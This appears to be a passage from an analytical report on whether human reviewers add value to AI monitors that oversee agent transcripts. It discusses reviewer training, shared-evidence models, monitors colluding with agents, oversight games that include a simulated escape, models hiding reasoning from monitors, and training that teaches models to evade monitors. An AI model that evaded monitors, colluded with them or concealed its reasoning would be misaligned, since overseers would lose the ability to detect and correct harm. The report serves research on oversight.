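But a short test can pick the wrong person. If 20 candidates would each catch 40% of the monitor's misses on average, and each is tested on 10 of those misses, there is about a two-in-three chance that the best score is 7 or higher. That candidate would look far better than the others through luck alone. The organisation should retest the top scorers on new cases, and could keep measuring them with planted test cases once they start work. This advice is based on arithmetic, not on an experiment on hiring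 reviewers.

### Teaching reviewers where the AI fails

Training can help people combine their judgments with an AI's more effectively, at least on some tasks. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs with an AI's help. They compared earlier human and AI answers to find groups of images where people relied on the AI too much or too little, then used a language model to describe each group. During training, people judged an example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the group's description and saw similar images.

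| Who decides | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons helped with traffic lights, where people and the AI were about equally accurate, but not with exam questions.

Stringham and colleagues suspected that team accuracy was the wrong measure of the lessons, because a person may realise the AI is probably wrong and still not know the answer. They repeated the exam-question test with 20 people and asked them only whether they would use the AI on each question. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating its failures. But their accuracy on questions about machine learning fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because they applied the warnings where they weren't relevant. The participants saw the same questions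 before and after the lessons, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement.

A reviewer on an oversight team needs to know which kinds of cases the monitor misses and be able to judge those cases. Warning a generalist that the monitor misses accounting fraud does little if they can't recognise it themselves.

A simpler approach is to show the AI's past accuracy on similar cases. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people predict incomes, most of them with help from an AI that was 80% accurate. Showing its accuracy on similar cases helped people judge when to trust it, perhaps slightly more than showing its confidence did. Both numbers were misleadingly high for half of the AI's mistakes, because the researchers deliberately chose the cases that way.

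Training can also change how much people rely on an AI without making them better at catching its errors. In an experiment from Pinski (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, 111 people classified images and could hand any of them to an AI. Those who had learned about the strengths and weaknesses of people and AI handed over 62% of the images, and the others handed over 48%. Handing an image over was usually sensible, because the researchers had chosen images that people classified correctly only 28% of the time. The training also made people less willing to keep using AI.

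None of these experiments used agent transcripts, so the case for training overseers with their methods rests partly on inference. Some of the gains credited to training may also come from practice, as they may have in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. An organisation could check this by giving one group lessons and another group the same amount of practice with feedback.

### Specialists and generalists

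The argument for mixing specialists and generalists is purely theoretical. Suppose a generalist catches 20% of the payment frauds that the monitor misses and an accountant catches 80%. The accountant is up to four times as useful per transcript on these cases, but perhaps no more useful than the generalist on others. Adding a second generalist would raise the catch rate to 36% if the two made independent errors, but would help little if both lacked the same accounting knowledge.

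Generalists could read the mixed cases and pass anything involving payments to the accountant. This saves the accountant time, but the accountant never sees a fraud that the generalists don't recognise as a payment case. The accountant should also read a small random sample of the transcripts that the generalists cleared.

### Adding a different monitor instead of a person

Unlike a person, a second AI monitor can read all 9,761 passed transcripts. If it caught 5% of the first monitor's misses, it would find 0.5 harmful transcripts a day, slightly more than the reviewers find in their 61 low-confidence readings. But it would also raise extra false alarms. A monitor that caught 30% of the misses and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts would find 3 more harmful ones a day and raise about 98 false alarms.

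The organisation could use those flags to choose which transcripts people read, instead of acting on the flags automatically. About 3% of the transcripts newly flagged by the second monitor would be harmful, compared with 1% of the low-confidence transcripts. If reviewers read 61 of the newly flagged transcripts a day, and their errors were independent of both monitors', they would find about 1.3 harmful ones a day, three times as many as before. These figures are based on assumed numbers, so the organisation would need to measure the real rates on its own transcripts.

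The second monitor should check something different from the first, since even models from different companies share many errors. One option is a fixed rule that flags every change to a supplier's bank details. It would raise many false alarms, but a persuasive email in the transcript couldn't stop it from flagging a change. But a rule can catch only the failures that someone thought to write down, so people would still have to read randomly chosen transcripts to find new ones.

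## Whether people keep adding value as AI improves

Human reviewers may stop adding value when a team installs a better AI monitor. Whether they do depends on how much of their evidence the monitor also has and how well they use its output.

### A model of shared evidence

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a person and an AI estimate the same unknown quantity from many small, equally informative clues. Each averages the clues they have, and the person then sees the AI's estimate and makes the decision. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

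The person knows how accurate the AI is but shows correlation neglect, as the radiologists did, and so counts the shared clues twice. Let H be the amount of evidence in the person's clues, A the amount in the AI's, and P the amount that both had before seeing the case. The average squared errors are

person alone: 1/(P + H)

AI alone: 1/(P + A)

person with AI: 1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A.

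The last term is the error added by the overlap. The table shows which option has the smallest error when P and H are both 1, so A is the AI's evidence as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | A below 2.56 | A above 2.56 |
| 60% | A below 0.4 | A from 0.4 to 1.21 | A above 1.21 |
| 80% | A below 1 | Never | A above 1 |

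When the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps, because most of its clues are new to the person. Between 50% and an upper limit (75% here), a weak AI makes the person perform worse, and only a stronger one helps. Above the upper limit, the person with AI is never the best option, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

In every row, the AI alone has a lower error than the assisted person once it has enough evidence. When the overlap is 25% and the AI has three times the person's evidence, the AI's error is 0.25 and the assisted person's is 0.26. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would have an error of 0.245. The person therefore still knows something useful, but double counting the shared evidence adds more error than that knowledge removes.

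### What the prediction of automation assumes

The prediction depends most on the assumption that people never learn to use the AI better. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone. A formula that combined separate judgements, with weights estimated from past cases, might do nearly as well, but the model doesn't include that option. It also leaves out the person's time, which might not be worth spending to reduce the error from 0.25 to 0.245.

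Another assumption is that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves. This would be true if a better AI picked up extra clues at random from a fixed pool, because the shared and unshared clues would then grow in proportion. New sensors or new kinds of data could change the overlap, and people could also change it by focusing on clues the AI lacks.

The AI must also have access to enough evidence to pass the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 clues. The AI can reach 500 of them, and the person has 250, half of which are among those 500. The overlap is 25%, so the AI alone is the best option only if it has more than 2.56 times the person's evidence. Even if the AI used all 500 clues, it would have only twice as much, so the assisted person would remain the best option. A reviewer who can telephone a supplier may be in this position until the AI can make such calls too.

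When harm is rare, the amount of evidence can also be a poor guide to its value. In a medical example from the same paper, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's view is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%, which might justify a risky treatment that one flag alone would not.

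### Uneven abilities

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary for three reasons. The first is that AI ability is "jagged", meaning that an AI that is better than people in a field overall may still do unexpectedly badly on some problems in it.

AI's uneven ability helps a team only if people are good at the problems AI handles badly and someone can find those problems. Routing produced a clear gain in only one of the three oversight experiments. Better AI may also leave fewer such problems, as the fact-checking predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol suggested. Because AI's ability is uneven, people will probably keep having something to correct, but a team may not be able to benefit.

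People might also contribute even when they can't judge a whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* considers problems that span several specialities, where no single expert can tell whether an advanced AI is right. A cardiologist may still be able to say that a case isn't a heart problem. If there are five possible answers and four specialists each correctly rule out a different one, the remaining answer is the right one. This works only for problems that divide along the lines of people's expertise.

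### Authority over human values

Jain and colleagues' second reason is that human values keep changing and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. They describe human preferences as a "slice" of the data on which people are by definition more accurate than AI.

That is true of people as a whole, but a particular reviewer may not be more accurate than an AI. Suppose 80% of users prefer the first of two replies. An AI that predicts the majority's choice matches the preference of 80% of users. If a randomly chosen user reviews the replies and answers with their own preference, they agree with another random user only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

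In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test of whether an AI can replace the people who label data. They tried it with six models on ten datasets and found that the AI could sometimes replace the human labelers. But the test needs a sample of human labels, and so would any check on whether an AI predicts people's values correctly.

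People's authority over values is therefore a reason for them to keep setting the standard and checking that the AI meets it, though this may take little work. If an AI agrees with a panel of people about 95% of the time, the developer needs about 460 of the panel's decisions to estimate that rate to within 2 percentage points, whether the AI judges a thousand transcripts or a billion. The developer would have to repeat the check as values and situations changed.

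### Distrust of AI overseers

The third reason is that a capable AI might deliberately sabotage the rating process. People can do this too, but Jain and colleagues point out that institutions have long experience deciding whom to trust and guarding against bad actors.

This argument supports using a judge who wouldn't join in the deception, but that judge could be a different AI. Suppose the first monitor is colluding with the agent and passes everything it does. A human reviewer would miss 40% of the harmful transcripts. A second AI monitor would miss 10% if it were honest, but with probability c it would also collude and miss them all, so its expected miss rate is c + 0.1(1 − c). The human has the lower miss rate only if c is above one-third, and even then the second monitor can read far more transcripts.

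We can't estimate c from the correlations between models' errors, because those correlations come mostly from honest mistakes. The value of c is probably higher when the monitor is a copy of the agent than when it is a model from another developer. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside developers and test their claims about their monitors, including whether the monitors can be trusted. People would then add value by investigating the monitor, even if they could no longer improve its individual verdicts.

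### A widening accuracy gap

The case against people continuing to add value starts from the weighting condition. Combining a less accurate person's score with the AI's improves on the AI's alone only if the correlation between their errors is below σA/σH, the ratio of the standard deviation of the AI's errors to that of the person's. If the AI's errors shrink and the person's don't, that limit falls.

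In the shared-evidence model, the correlation also rises. It equals λ√(A/H), while the limit equals √(H/A). The table shows both for an overlap of 25%, and how much the best possible weighting would reduce the AI's error variance, excluding the evidence that the person and the AI both had beforehand.

| AI's evidence relative to the person's | Error correlation | Highest correlation at which the person helps | Reduction in error variance |
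|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 1.00 | 37.5% |
| 2 times | 0.35 | 0.71 | 12.5% |
| 3 times | 0.43 | 0.58 | 2.5% |
| 4 times | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

The two correlations are equal when λA = H, which is when the AI has every clue the person has. Until then, including the person with perfect weighting always helps, but the gain becomes small long before it disappears. When the gain is that small, a developer would also need many cases with known answers to find the right weight.

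### Oversight by a weaker judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker overseers cope with stronger systems. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent: the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, a search for flaws hidden in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. For general ability, they used the models' Elo ratings from a website where people vote on models' answers. Elo is a scale borrowed from chess, and a gap of 400 points means voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 91% of the time.

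From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap. Their estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a weak trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step has to succeed.

| Game | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

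The debate estimate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The estimates fall further for larger gaps.

People don't improve with each new generation of models, so their value as overseers depends mostly on how much opponents gain from being more capable. In debate and the simulated escape, stronger opponents did little better than weaker ones, while more capable overseers did better. In the code game, opponents gained more from ability than overseers did. Stronger models were more likely to produce code that worked as intended, but their hidden flaws were no harder to detect.

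All the overseers were AI models, so the estimates don't show how well people would do as overseers. Engels and colleagues remark that the flaws in the code were often obvious to people, but they didn't test this. The opponents were also following instructions to deceive in simplified games, which are very different from real escape attempts.

### Longer and less complete records

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) in December. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

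One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning, which monitors can read. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports on tests by AISI in which GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, and more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and its tests don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

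Neither people nor AI monitors can check reasoning that is missing, so this trend doesn't favour either of them. Long reasoning gives AI monitors an advantage because they read faster. 凤凰网科技 mentions reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need two hours to read 30,000 words.

An AI summary would save that time, but the reviewer would then see only evidence that the AI already has. In the model of shared evidence, even a perfect combination then gains nothing from the person. A reviewer can avoid this problem by using background knowledge, reading parts of the original, or checking facts outside the transcript.

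### Training against a monitor

How developers use the monitor can also change error correlations. If they penalise a model during training for whatever the monitor flags, the model learns to avoid behaviour the monitor detects, but nothing discourages the harmful behaviour it misses.

Suppose a model produces 100 harmful transcripts. The monitor catches 80 of them and a reviewer catches 70. Training with a judge then removes 90% of the harmful transcripts that the judge would have caught and leaves the rest unchanged.

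| | Harmful transcripts | Monitor catches | Reviewer catches | Only the reviewer catches | Neither catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80 (80%) | 70 (70%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| After training against the monitor | 28 | 8 (29%) | 16 (57%) | 10 (36%) | 10 (36%) |
| After training against both | 19 | 8 (42%) | 7 (37%) | 1 (5%) | 10 (53%) |

Training against the monitor makes the reviewer far more valuable, because most of the remaining harm is of kinds the monitor misses. Training against both the monitor and the reviewer removes this advantage. In either case, a developer who estimated the reviewer's added value before training would be badly wrong afterwards. The example suggests keeping some reviewers' verdicts out of training, so that those reviewers can still find the harm that remains.

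The example optimistically assumes that the missed behaviour doesn't increase. A model might instead learn to do the same harm in ways the monitor can't see, so the total might hardly fall.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that the ability to monitor models' written reasoning may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Some loss of monitorability may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe extra training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. This training uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

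There is little evidence on whether people resist training pressure better than AI monitors. Jain and colleagues say that people "might" be more robust, but cite no test. They also describe how unreliable human feedback can reward answers that only look good, such as misleading or flattering ones, so training can exploit people's blind spots too. Anthropic's testers missed far more dangerous commands than its monitor did, but that experiment didn't train an agent against either.

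A direct test would train one copy of a model against an AI monitor and another against human reviewers, then have independent investigators measure how much of the remaining harm each judge catches. Both judges would have to give the same number of verdicts during training. An AI monitor can give millions and people only thousands, so with unequal numbers, people might seem more robust only because the model had fewer chances to learn their weaknesses.
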